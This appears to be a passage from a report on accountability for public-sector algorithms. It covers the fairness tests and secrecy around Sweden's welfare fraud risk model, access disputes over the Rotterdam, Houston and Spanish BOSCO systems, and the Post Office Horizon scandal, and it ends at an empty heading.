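For each selected application, staff asked the employer and the preschool whether parent and child had been absent. From November 2016 they usually did this before payment, so the family had to wait for its money. Previously, when staff found a mistake, a caseworker judged whether it might have been deliberate before sending the case to the fraud investigators. The agency changed this so that any mistake was enough if the application had a high risk score and the parent had already claimed a certain amount of the benefit. The agency therefore used the score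 in deciding whom to suspect of a crime, as well as whose application to check. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*, the investigators can search a person's social media accounts, obtain data from banks and schools, and interview neighbours.

The agency's own staff probably built the model. Arnek and Lovén describe its development as an internal project and name no supplier. In a report to the government, Försäkringskassan (2025) said it had chosen to build up its own AI expertise, had about 25 people in an applied AI unit, and made limited use of machine learning to produce risk profiles. But its systematic work on AI began only in 2019, years after the pilot, so the report does not establish who wrote the original model, and consultants or commercial software may have been used. In its public defence of the model, the agency has not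 cited a supplier's trade secrets as a reason for withholding information.

### Three years of refused requests

ISF, the inspectorate that supervises Swedish social insurance, based its 2018 finding on data it had obtained about the people investigated in 2017. It compared each group's share of the mistakes that the model found with that group's share of the mistakes in a random sample, and concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment". The agency replied that it was unclear whether ISF's methods were accepted ways of testing equal treatment. The model stayed in use after ISF published its conclusion.

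In 2020 the agency's own data protection officer questioned whether the system was legal. Computer Weekly reports that the officer objected that the agency had no legal basis for profiling people under the General Data Protection Regulation.

Lighthouse Reports (2024), an investigative newsroom, first asked the agency for information in October 2021. Over three years the newsroom sent dozens of requests, almost all of which the agency refused, and went to court twice. The agency would not say whether it had trained its models on random samples or how many people the models had flagged. As an experiment, the journalists requested figures that the agency had already printed in its annual reports, and the agency replied that the figures were confidential.

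They eventually got the dataset behind ISF's 2018 report from ISF itself, after the agency had refused to release it. An inspectorate's copy of the evidence can therefore be useful to outsiders even if the inspectorate cannot make the agency change anything. Lighthouse had sent requests in nine countries and judged the Swedish agency by far the least transparent. It had obtained code that it could run in France and in the Netherlands, where Rotterdam disclosed its model.

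### What the fairness tests found

The dataset covered 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random. The data showed whether staff found a mistake in each person's case, but not whether it was deliberate. Lighthouse Reports worked with the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet to test the results against six statistical definitions of fairness.

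The simplest, demographic parity, compares how often the model selects people from different groups, whether or not they made a mistake. The false positive rate is the share of people without a mistake whom the model nevertheless selects. Predictive parity concerns precision, the share of selected people who did make a mistake. The main results were:

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | Chance of selection for people without a mistake | Precision |
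|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Over 1.5 times higher for women | Over 1.7 times higher for women | 1.08 times higher for men |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Almost 2.5 times higher for foreign background | 2.4 times higher for foreign background | 1.20 times higher for foreign background |
| Without and with a university degree | Over 3.3 times higher without a degree | Over 3 times higher without a degree | 1.19 times higher without a degree |
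| Income below and above the median | 2.97 times higher below | Over 3 times higher below | 1.09 times higher below |

A person has a "foreign background" if they or both their parents were born abroad. The model selected about 0.5% of the roughly 978,000 people who applied that year, so even in the groups it selected most often, the great majority were not investigated.

A model usually cannot satisfy all these definitions of fairness at once if some groups make more mistakes than others. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 300 people in A and 100 in B have made a mistake. The model selects 150 people from A and 50 from B, and 60% of those selected in each group have made a mistake, so precision is equal. But the model has also selected 60 of the 700 people in A who had made no mistake, or 8.6%, and only 20 of the 900 in B, or 2.2%. A civil rights group would call this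 unfair to A, and the agency could answer that a selected person from either group was equally likely to have made a mistake.

The random sample matters because it shows each group's share of the mistakes. In the example, group A makes 75% of the mistakes and accounts for 75% of the people selected, so the model passes a test known as equal burden. The Swedish model failed that test because women, people with a foreign background, people without a degree and people on lower incomes each made up a larger share of the people selected than of the people with mistakes in the random sample.

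The evidence is strongest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, yet the model selected them more often and was slightly less precise when it did. For the other three groups the agency had a partial defence, because the people it selected from them were more likely to have made a mistake. But the model was also more likely to miss mistakes by people with a Swedish background, a degree or an above-median income. This conflicts with the principle Van der Linden defended in the Dutch case, that people who make the same mistake should have the same chance of being checked.

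The journalists' estimates for each group rest on a few hundred people at most, because only about a third of the random cases contained a mistake. They resampled the data 10,000 times to check that chance did not explain the differences. They could not combine characteristics to look at, for example, women born abroad. Without the model or a list of its indicators, they also could not explain why it favoured some groups. The agency refused to give them data for later years.

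### The agency's own test of equal treatment

After ISF's criticism, the agency designed a fairness procedure, which Lighthouse obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The first step compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the random sample. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. Staff take the second step only if the group fails the first. It compares the group's share of everyone selected with its share of those found to have made a mistake, and the group fails if the two differ by more than 10 percentage points. The legal department then reviews the results and decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

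These limits are generous. Men made up about 44% of the random sample, so their share of the people selected could fall almost to 22%, or about three and a half women for every man, before the model failed the first step. The second step covers only people the model has already selected, so it cannot detect mistakes that the model misses in other groups.

When Lighthouse applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, because their share had halved. They passed the second step, so the agency could have kept the model as it was. The agency confirmed in an interview that it used the procedure, but it would not say how often or release any results. An agency that fully controls a model's specification also decides what counts as fair, and this one chose a test that its model passed despite the differences in the table.

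Anders Viseth, who oversaw the model, did not dispute the journalists' analysis. He argued that being selected for investigation did not disadvantage anyone, because a human investigator made the final decision. That is hard to accept because payments stopped during the investigation and, from late 2016, a high score could turn a simple mistake into a fraud case. When Lighthouse asked why the agency had an equal treatment procedure if selection harmed nobody, the agency answered that it had considered one "appropriate".

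Viseth's other argument, that the model was accurate, has more support. In 2017 staff found a mistake for 64% of the people the model selected, but in 34% of the randomly chosen applications. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's advantage, because the agency checked several applications from some of the people selected and so had more chances to find a mistake. Arnek and Lovén estimated that the checks based on the model prevented about SEK 28 million in wrong payments that year, around 3% of the SEK 898 million they thought the agency paid out wrongly. The SEK 28 million excludes money recovered later and any deterrent effect.

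### Whether disclosure would help fraudsters

The agency's main reason for secrecy was that people who knew how the system worked could avoid detection. It told Computer Weekly that the administrative court of appeal in Stockholm had upheld this position. Asked whether the agency should be more open, Viseth said, "I don't think we need to be."

The argument for secrecy is sound for some information. If the model gave a high score to parents who claimed five days in a row, anyone who knew this could split a false claim into two shorter ones. An agency can therefore reasonably keep the list of indicators, their weights and the cut-off score from the public while the model is in use.

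But the agency applied the same argument to information that would be of little or no use to a fraudster. Parents can't change where they were born, so they couldn't use that information to lower their score. At most, a dishonest couple might learn from the fairness results that the father should make the claims, and ISF had already published results by group in 2018. It is also unclear how knowing the number of people flagged would help anybody cheat. Arnek and Lovén had published that number for each year from 2014 to 2017, along with the share of people with mistakes and a description of how the checks worked. In 2024 Viseth still described the agency's models as among the most accurate it had, so those disclosures do not seem to have done much damage.

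The agency also used the argument to protect its estimate of fraud. It claimed that parents deliberately took SEK 800 million of the SEK 1.3 billion it wrongly paid out each year. The figure came from a random sample in which the agency counted an application as fraud if it contained two or more incorrect days, without investigating intent. By that definition, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. The agency refused to explain why it had chosen two, saying that an explanation would make fraud easier. But the cut-off sorted cases after a random check and did not affect whom the model would select.

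Few of the agency's suspicions ended in a conviction. In 2022 it investigated 5,520 suspected frauds involving this benefit and reported 1,686 of them to the police. In 2023 prosecutors reported outcomes in 1,054 cases, of which 166 were convictions and 83 were plea bargains. Fraud is hard to prove, so these numbers do not show how common it is. But they make it more important that outsiders can check the estimate, because the agency used it to justify both the model and the secrecy around it.

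The risk of evasion is a reason to withhold details from the public, but not from an inspector who can keep them confidential. The agency could have given a regulator the whole model and published only the results by group, the number of people selected and the share with mistakes.

### An inspection that ended without a ruling

On 19 June 2025 the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection of the agency, citing the Lighthouse article as one of its reasons. In its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY asked how the agency selected parents for checks, what personal data it used, whether AI was involved and whether it had carried out a data protection impact assessment. The agency had to provide everything IMY needed, but could mark any answers it considered secret. IMY planned to ask more precise questions about legality later. If it found violations,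 it could reprimand the agency, order changes or, in some cases, impose a fine.

The agency replied on 5 September that it had used a machine-learning model but had withdrawn it a little over a month earlier and had no current plans to bring it back. IMY closed the case on 18 November. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explains that the processing it had meant to examine had ended, so there was no need to investigate further. The decision does not address whether the model had been lawful.

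The agency has given slightly different explanations for withdrawing the model. According to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*, a spokesperson said that the agency had stopped using it so that it could assess whether the model complied with the EU's AI Act, and that the agency now received data on absences directly from employers. In December 2025 the agency told the national audit office, Riksrevisionen, that some of the indicators risked breaching the Act's prohibitions. It still denied that the model had disadvantaged anyone in a way that Swedish discrimination law forbids.

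Because the agency owned the model, it could withdraw it easily, with no contract to end or supplier to consult. But the withdrawal also ended the only inspection that could have led to a binding decision. The Dutch case suggests that IMY did not have to stop, since the Dutch data protection authority ruled on the childcare benefits model eight months after the tax office had stopped using it. A Swedish ruling would have shown other agencies which indicators they could use, and people whom the model had wrongly selected could have relied on the ruling in a claim.

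Riksrevisionen's *Etnisk diskriminering* (2026) reports that Sweden's equality ombudsman did not investigate either. After the 2024 articles, the ombudsman invited people who thought the model had discriminated against them to complain, but nobody did. It could have started an inquiry on its own initiative, but doubted that this would be worthwhile without a victim who could receive compensation. Such an inquiry could have led at most to criticism that the agency was free to ignore.

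The lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody was harmed. Parents did not know that a model had selected them, and could not compare their treatment with other people's. From 2022 to 2024 the ombudsman received 41 complaints of ethnic discrimination concerning social insurance, unemployment insurance or student aid, and took up none of them. A regulator that waits for complaints will probably miss this kind of discrimination when people don't know why an agency selected them.

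Riksrevisionen examined seven agencies and concluded that the state's work against ethnic discrimination in official decisions was not effective. Försäkringskassan now reviews its risk profiles before using them and removes or adjusts indicators that could discriminate. It was still developing a method for checking whom the profiles select in use, although ISF had done such a check in 2018. Several agencies were unsure whether privacy law allowed them to compare outcomes by ethnic origin. Riksrevisionen pointed out that country of birth does not always count as sensitive data, and that interviews and observation of casework require no such data.

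The government agreed with much of this. In its reply of 20 August, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statens arbete för att motverka risker för etnisk diskriminering* (Regeringen, 2026), it announced that the ombudsman would help agencies investigate these risks, including those from AI and automated decisions. The ombudsman must report by March 2028. The task consists of giving advice and exchanging experience, and it gives no one a new power to inspect a model.

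### Denmark, Norway and Trelleborg

According to Computer Weekly, Amnesty International criticised Denmark's welfare agency on similar grounds in November 2024, two weeks before the Swedish articles. Amnesty reported that the agency's AI tools amounted to mass surveillance and risked discriminating against disabled people, migrants, refugees and racialised groups. A risk of discrimination is a weaker finding than the Swedish one, which rests on the results of thousands of investigations.

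Norway's labour and welfare agency appears to have sought outside scrutiny of a model before using it, by taking it to the data protection regulator's sandbox, a scheme for supervised testing. That would avoid Sweden's problem of inspection starting a decade late, though a regulator that sees only a plan cannot measure whom the model will select in practice. In the Swedish municipality of Trelleborg, a court seems to have opened automation that the municipality had bought to outside inspection. If so, the bought system became more open than one that a national agency had apparently built itself, under the same freedom-of-information rules.

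### The plan for a shared AI workshop

Sweden may soon build more of its public AI in-house. A government-appointed AI commission proposed an "AI workshop" in which public bodies would develop tools together. In its spring 2025 budget, the government proposed funding Försäkringskassan and the tax agency to study how to set it up. Försäkringskassan supports the idea and argues that it is not cost-effective for every public body to develop AI alone. By May 2025 it had also begun expanding its computing capacity and building an AI platform that other agencies could use.

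A workshop would give small public bodies an alternative to buying from a company, but it would also separate the agency that uses a tool from the one that wrote it. Suppose Försäkringskassan develops a risk model and a municipality uses it to check applications for housing support. A resident who asks why she was selected would go to the municipality, which might have no more access to the model than to a vendor's. If Försäkringskassan withheld the model's details, as it did with its own models, the municipality could not answer her. The public bodies could prevent this by agreeing beforehand who may see the model, who tests whether its results differ between groups, and who must fix it.

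Shared expertise would not remove every obstacle either. In February 2026 Försäkringskassan (2026) responded to a new ISF report on automation and AI in social insurance, this time without objections. ISF had found that the agencies could automate more steps, but that complicated benefit rules, too little reliable digital information and the upkeep of old IT systems limited how far they could go.

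## Trade secrets and access to code: Rotterdam, Houston and Spain

The Swedish agency withheld its model without citing any company's rights. An agency that buys its software has a further reason to refuse, because the supplier may own the code and want to keep it from competitors. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 information requests to public bodies in a dozen countries. Authorities typically refused on the grounds that disclosure would either make fraud easier or expose proprietary technology.

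The second ground can rest on trade secrecy or copyright. Trade secret protection covers information that is valuable to a company because its competitors don't have it, and ends once the information becomes public. Copyright restricts the copying of a program, and the owner keeps it even after publishing the code. A public body can hold the copyright in software that its own staff wrote. Neither right rules out a confidential inspection of the code.

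### What each kind of access reveals

People who want to inspect a system often ask for its source code, but this is only one of the things an auditor might need.

| Material | What an auditor can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | What the system should do, which facts it uses and how its owners tested it | Whether the program follows the documents |
| Outputs | Whom the system selected or refused, and how results differ between groups | The reasons, and the number of errors unless somebody has checked the cases |
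| Queries to the model | How the result changes when the auditor alters one fact about a person | Faults in combinations that the auditor didn't try |
| Code and model weights | The exact calculation, including steps that no document mentions | Whether a model learned from sound examples |
| Training data | Who is in the examples and, if the labels are included, what investigators concluded about them | How staff use the results |

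Suppose a program decides who gets help with rent. The documents state that applicants must live at the address they give. The outputs show that the program refuses students twice as often as other people. An auditor submits test applications and finds that a student with a second address on file fails, while the same student without one passes. The code contains the rule responsible, which rejects anyone with two addresses. The documents don't mention this rule, which a programmer may have added to deal with duplicate records.

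The source code may reveal much less about a model that learns from data. It usually describes how to train the model, while the weights that training produces are in a separate file. An agency could publish all its source code and outsiders might still be unable to calculate any scores. With the weights, an auditor could see that a second address raises the score, but might need the training data to find out why. The reason might be, for example, that investigators had mostly visited students.

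### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's fraud model

Rotterdam built a model with help from the consultancy Accenture to decide which of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports says the city began using it in 2017, while van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) say 2018. When the system launched, Accenture praised its "sophisticated data-driven approach" as an example to other cities. The city took over development in 2018, according to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center.

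The version that became famous was therefore largely the city's responsibility. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analysed the model Rotterdam used in 2020 and 2021, which the city had been retraining every year. About 70% of its variables were also in the 2017–18 version, so much of the early design had survived.

The model used 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of their last relationship, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It had 500 decision trees. Each tree used up to nine questions to sort people and assign them a number, and each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model combined the numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1. The only practical way to understand 500 trees is to run them, whereas anyone could read the Dutch tax office's scorecards.

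The city ranked recipients by score and referred the top tenth for investigation. That would be 3,000 of the 30,000 recipients, but the city selected about 1,000 people a year on average, so it presumably did not investigate everyone in that group. Some people only had to send bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. A small mistake could reduce or end a person's benefit, or leave them with a large repayment.

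It took the journalists nearly two years to get what they needed. In reply to their first request, the city sent the code used to train the model, a list of variables and their importance, performance evaluations, and the handbook for its data scientists. These showed which variables the model used, but the journalists could not score anyone with them. The city handed over the trained model only after months of negotiation and, according to Lighthouse Reports, the prospect of court action.

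Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable's distribution instead. The file with the charts also contained the real rows of data behind them, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that this was a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided that the public interest justified keeping it until they had published their analysis. Feathers (2023) pointed out in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming. Of the dozens of cities Lighthouse contacted, only Rotterdam gave this much access.

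Accenture's rights play little part in this account. Rotterdam said it withheld the training data to protect the privacy of welfare recipients. The city had been developing the model itself since 2018, which probably made the later version easier to release. It had also stopped using the model more than a year before agreeing to release it, so nobody could use the details to avoid an investigation.

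### What the Rotterdam experiments found

Braun and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In the first, they compared groups of real people in the training data, for example by checking what share of men and what share of women scored in the top tenth. In the second, they made two copies of the data that differed only in one characteristic. Everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other, so any difference in the scores had to come from gender.

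The results for parents show why both tests were useful. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data as a whole. But when the journalists changed the data so that everybody had one child, and changed nothing else, the share in the high-risk group was only 1.09 times what it should have been. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship.

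Gender had a larger effect than the simple comparison suggested. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but the gap grew to almost 0.02 when only gender changed, so something else in the records must have been lowering women's scores or raising men's. In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group.

Language had a larger effect. When the journalists set everyone's Dutch to poor, the model flagged 2.22 times as many people as when they set it to proficient. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already concluded that selecting people by language is indirect discrimination by origin. One variable recorded each person's language as a number. Many people had the code 0, and they were overrepresented in the high-risk group, but the city admitted it did not know what the code meant.

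Age was the most important variable, and the model gave younger people higher scores. Combining characteristics produced the largest differences. The model labelled more than five times as many people high-risk in a copy of the data where everyone was a migrant mother as in a copy where everyone was a single Dutch man.

These tests could not show how often the model was wrong about each group, because the city withheld the labels that recorded whether investigators had found a breach of the rules. The journalists therefore could not compare false accusations across groups, as they later did in Sweden. But the data showed that Rotterdam's model had little basis for judging young people. Only 52 people in its training data, or 0.4%, were under 27, compared with almost 7% of the city's welfare recipients. The journalists could criticize this only because the city had released the data by accident.

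Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. About 21% of random checks found some breach of the rules. If the evaluation compared success rates, about 32% of the model's checks would have found a breach. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing", a harsher judgment than the city's figure suggests.

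The code also contained a fairness test, which checked whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were overrepresented in the top tenth. The handbook did not mention it, and the city confirmed that it had not used the test. An auditor with only the documents would not have known about the test, and one with only the code might have assumed that staff ran it.

Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, almost two years before the journalists published their findings. Another WIRED story, republished by the Pulitzer Center, attributes the decision to outside auditors' findings that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of the data could bias the results. The city told Lighthouse that its own assessments had found bias it could not remove. Before suspending the model, the city had changed the selection of variables four times.

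The city accepted the main findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. Annemarie de Rotte, its director of income, said that the city had released the model partly to learn from others. But it declined to share details of the replacement it was developing, so outsiders could inspect only the model it had abandoned.

### The secret teacher scores in Houston

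In Houston, a company's trade secret did prevent teachers from checking decisions about them. The Houston Independent School District bought teacher ratings from SAS, which also supplied fraud-detection software to Michigan. SAS's EVAAS software estimated a teacher's effect on pupils by comparing those pupils' progress in standardised tests with that of other pupils in Texas. The district used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. SAS kept the code secret, and the district neither checked the scores nor hired anybody to check them.

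The teachers' union and several teachers sued. On 4 May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith allowed their constitutional due process claim to go to trial. He reasoned that a score could be wrong because of bad data or faulty code, and that teachers at risk of losing their jobs needed a meaningful way to find such mistakes. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert witness, who had much greater access to the code during the lawsuit, could not reproduce the scores either.

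Correcting a score would have been difficult even if a teacher had found a mistake. The district had told teachers that changing one teacher's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, so it had a financial reason to leave mistakes uncorrected. It had also said that a rerun could alter everyone else's scores. For example, if the records credited a teacher with ten pupils who were really in a colleague's class, correcting them would change both teachers' results and might slightly change the averages used to judge the rest.

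Smith rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. He thought a school district could rationally use an imprecise measure of teaching, and he did not find that any particular score was wrong. He also did not order SAS to publish its code. He thought that if secret scores were incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy was to stop the district from using them for such decisions, and SAS could keep its code secret.

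The ruling left open whether the district had violated any teacher's rights and how much information would have been enough. A trial might have answered both questions, but the sides settled in October 2017. The district, which had already stopped buying the scores from SAS, agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers could not verify them. The teachers did not gain a way to check their old scores, and because the ruling came from a trial court, it does not bind other courts.

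### Spain's claim to copyright in its own program

In November 2017, the Spanish government introduced BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. According to the court ruling, the discount on the energy charge is 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. Applicants apply to an electricity company, which enters their household's details in BOSCO. The program follows fixed rules, checks the details against official records and reports whether the applicant qualifies. The company has to accept the result.

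BOSCO gives no reason when it rejects an applicant. Suppose a widow with a small pension is rejected. She can complain to a consumer office, but she doesn't know whether the program misread her pension, counted the wrong people in her household or applied the rules correctly. If the cause is an error in the code, the program will also reject everyone else in her position.

Civio, a Spanish organisation that monitors public institutions, reported errors of this kind in 2019, saying that BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the legislation did not require. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries received the discount. Civio blamed the complicated procedure and the lack of explanations as well as the software, so the figure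 does not show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. The ministry did not answer. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered it to hand over the specification and test results, but agreed that copyright protected the code. Two courts then ruled against Civio, in 2021 and 2024.

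The Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) describes BOSCO as a program created by the public administration. The state had said the same when it argued that others could use the code to replicate its work. So the state was claiming intellectual property, usually a supplier's reason for secrecy, in a program it had written to carry out its own legislation.

The government also argued that disclosing the code would be dangerous. A technology official at the industry ministry warned that attackers could search the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach tax and social security records, which might reveal, for example, that an applicant had been a victim of domestic violence. The official added that they could also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre advised that revealing source code makes any program's weaknesses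 more serious.

The government also argued that nobody needed the code, because the legislation set out the conditions for the discount and an applicant who disagreed with a refusal could prove that they met the conditions. Civio also had a document explaining how the program worked and a set of test cases showing how it should treat different applicants. The lower courts agreed with the government. They regarded BOSCO as a tool within an administrative procedure and thought the legality of a decision depended on the legislation, whatever the software did.

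On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ruled in Civio's favour. It rejected one of Civio's arguments, that BOSCO was in effect legislation and so had no copyright. But it held that copyright does not automatically justify refusing access, and that a public body must weigh the likely harm against the public interest. Copyright exists mainly to reward creators and help them recover their investment. The court thought these purposes carried much less weight when a public administration had created a program for a public function and was not competing in a market.

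The court treated the security argument similarly. Revealing any source code carries some risk, so if a general warning were enough, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public program. The code did not contain applicants' personal data. The judges added that outside scrutiny can help find weaknesses, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

The court also did not think that documents were enough. A functional description explains what BOSCO is supposed to do, but an outsider needs the code to check exactly whether its instructions match the legislation. Access to the code mattered more because BOSCO's results came without reasons and Spain had no independent authority to supervise such programs. The court suggested that the state could limit the risk of misuse by making Civio sign a confidentiality agreement or prohibiting it from distributing the code.

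The judgment requires transparency about automated decisions but holds only that this may sometimes include access to source code, and much of its reasoning depends on BOSCO's role in deciding a social right. This is narrower than Civio's (2025) announcement that the ruling now applied to any algorithm used by public administrations that affects citizens.

A program owned by a company would be a harder case. Spain's transparency law covers information that public bodies acquire as well as what they produce, so a request could include bought software. But the company could argue that disclosure would harm its commercial interests, which is another ground for refusal under the law. The court's point about public authors would not help the requester, because a company does need to recover its investment. Confidential access might still be a reasonable compromise.

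After winning, Civio still did not have the code at the end of 2025, according to its management report for that year. In August 2026 the case archive on Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* contained the ministry's functional description, its test cases and court documents, but no source code. The state may still not have complied, or a confidentiality condition may have kept Civio from publishing what it received. Civio had asked for the version in use in 2018, and checking past refusals would require the code that was running when BOSCO made them.

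### Who could have allowed an inspection

Of the three cases, Houston is the closest to the usual story of a vendor blocking scrutiny, since SAS controlled the code and had a commercial reason to protect it. But the district chose to use the scores in decisions about dismissing teachers, even though SAS's secrecy made them impossible to check. It could have made independent checking a condition of buying the scores, or used them only to decide which teachers to offer more training.

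The Spanish government had no supplier to protect but chose to withhold the code, citing copyright and general security risks through seven years of proceedings. Rotterdam had a better reason to withhold its training data, which described real people's debts, health and relationships. But privacy did not justify withholding the model itself, which the city released only under pressure.

Public ownership still made disclosure easier. Rotterdam could hand over its model once it decided to, and the Spanish court could give the state's copyright less weight than a company's. In Houston, the judge left the company's trade secret intact. A confidential inspection could have answered most of the objections in all three places, but the inspector would have needed the means to reproduce the results. The teachers' expert in Houston had access to far more than the teachers did but still could not check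 any of the scores.

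## How errors are found and corrected after launch: two British systems

The expert who tried to reproduce the Houston scores was looking for errors that teachers suspected but could not prove. Correcting an error in a system already in use takes six steps. If a program that pays housing benefit drops the last digit of some rents, somebody first has to notice a sign of the error, such as a tenant's complaint, and then record it so that staff can connect it with similar complaints. A technician has to reproduce the fault, either by making it happen again or by tracing in the logs how it happened. A manager needs the authority to stop using the faulty part, and programmers have to repair it. Finally, the agency has to provide redress by finding and paying everyone who got too little. Each step needs evidence, and whoever holds the evidence can block the rest of the process.

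Fujitsu supplied Horizon, an accounting system, to Britain's state-owned Post Office under contract. Horizon follows fixed rules and is not AI, but it is the most fully documented case of how correction can fail when the supplier holds the evidence. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a risk model to check requests for advances on Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, and appears to have built it in-house.

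### What Fujitsu held and the Post Office could see

Fujitsu's subsidiary ICL began installing Horizon in post offices in 1999. Branch staff entered every sale, bill payment and pension withdrawal, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster, a self-employed person who ran the branch, to make up the difference. If a software fault made the calculated figure too high, the branch therefore appeared to be missing money.

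At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen failed to close after a subpostmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000, and each further key press recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded it four times in total, which left the branch £24,000 short on paper. The subpostmaster could see that the figure was wrong but could not find the cause from the reports on the branch terminal. Fujitsu later found that the same fault had affected dozens of other branches over the previous five years.

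Subpostmasters with a shortfall could call a helpline. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called about 90 times in 2004. Many callers later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having trouble, so each had reason to suspect a mistake or a thief in their own branch.

Fujitsu's support staff kept a known error log. Each entry described a fault's symptoms, its cause if known, and what to do when another branch reported it. This was a sensible way to connect separate complaints, but subpostmasters did not know the log existed. When they sued, the Post Office first questioned whether the log existed, then argued that it was irrelevant and under Fujitsu's control.

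Reproducing a fault required audit data, the full record of a branch's transactions, which Fujitsu stored. The Post Office had to request an extract for a particular branch and period, and subpostmasters could not request one themselves. The contract covered a limited number of requests a year, and Fujitsu charged for any beyond that. Post Office investigators therefore had a financial reason to do without the data, and in many cases they did.

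Fujitsu's staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely. Support teams may need such access to repair corrupted data, but it meant that the subpostmaster had not necessarily made every entry. In the older version of Horizon, an entry inserted by Fujitsu could look as if it came from the branch. The Post Office denied for years that this was possible.

Some Post Office employees knew better. In 2010 they met Fujitsu staff to discuss a fault that had removed discrepancies from the screens of about 60 branches but left them in the Post Office's central records. One proposed solution was for Fujitsu to alter the branches' figures. The meeting notes included warnings that altering the figures could raise questions about tampering, and that news of the fault could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's data.

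### Horizon data in court

The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation that claimed to have lost the money also investigated the loss and decided what to tell the defence. English courts presume a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, so a defendant who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence that only Fujitsu had.

In October 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about Horizon for the prosecution. The jury did not hear about the fault at the 60 branches, although Jenkins had written a note on it the month before. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had not told the courts about faults he knew of. Until 2020 the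 Post Office kept this advice from the people convicted in its prosecutions. Jenkins told the public inquiry in 2024 that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.

Defending a civil case was no easier. The Post Office sued Castleton for about £26,000, and he represented himself because he could not afford a lawyer. He lost in 2007 and had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

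The evidence emerged when 555 subpostmasters sued together and could pay for experts and lawyers to work through Fujitsu's log and incident tickets. On 16 December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He found that the original version was "not remotely robust", that later versions were better, and that Fujitsu could insert transactions without a subpostmaster's knowledge. BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal* points out that Fujitsu, which did not prosecute anyone, controlled technical evidence on which the prosecutions depended.

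The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, criticising the Post Office for failing to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew. Most convicted subpostmasters had still not appealed by 2024, when ITV dramatised their campaign and Parliament passed legislation to exonerate them as a group. Southern Riverina News' *Suffering of UK Post Office scandal laid bare in report* puts the number of convictions at about 1,000. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that only 50 to 60 of the people prosecuted were not convicted, and mentions suicide in 13 cases.

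Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It covers the human impact and compensation (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*, 2025). *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1* (Jones, 2025) quotes Williams's finding that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that its data were accurate. In July 2026 Williams was still completing the other five volumes and giving the people he criticises a chance to respond, so the inquiry had not yet ruled on how to divide the blame between the Post Office and Fujitsu.

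### Who has paid for Horizon

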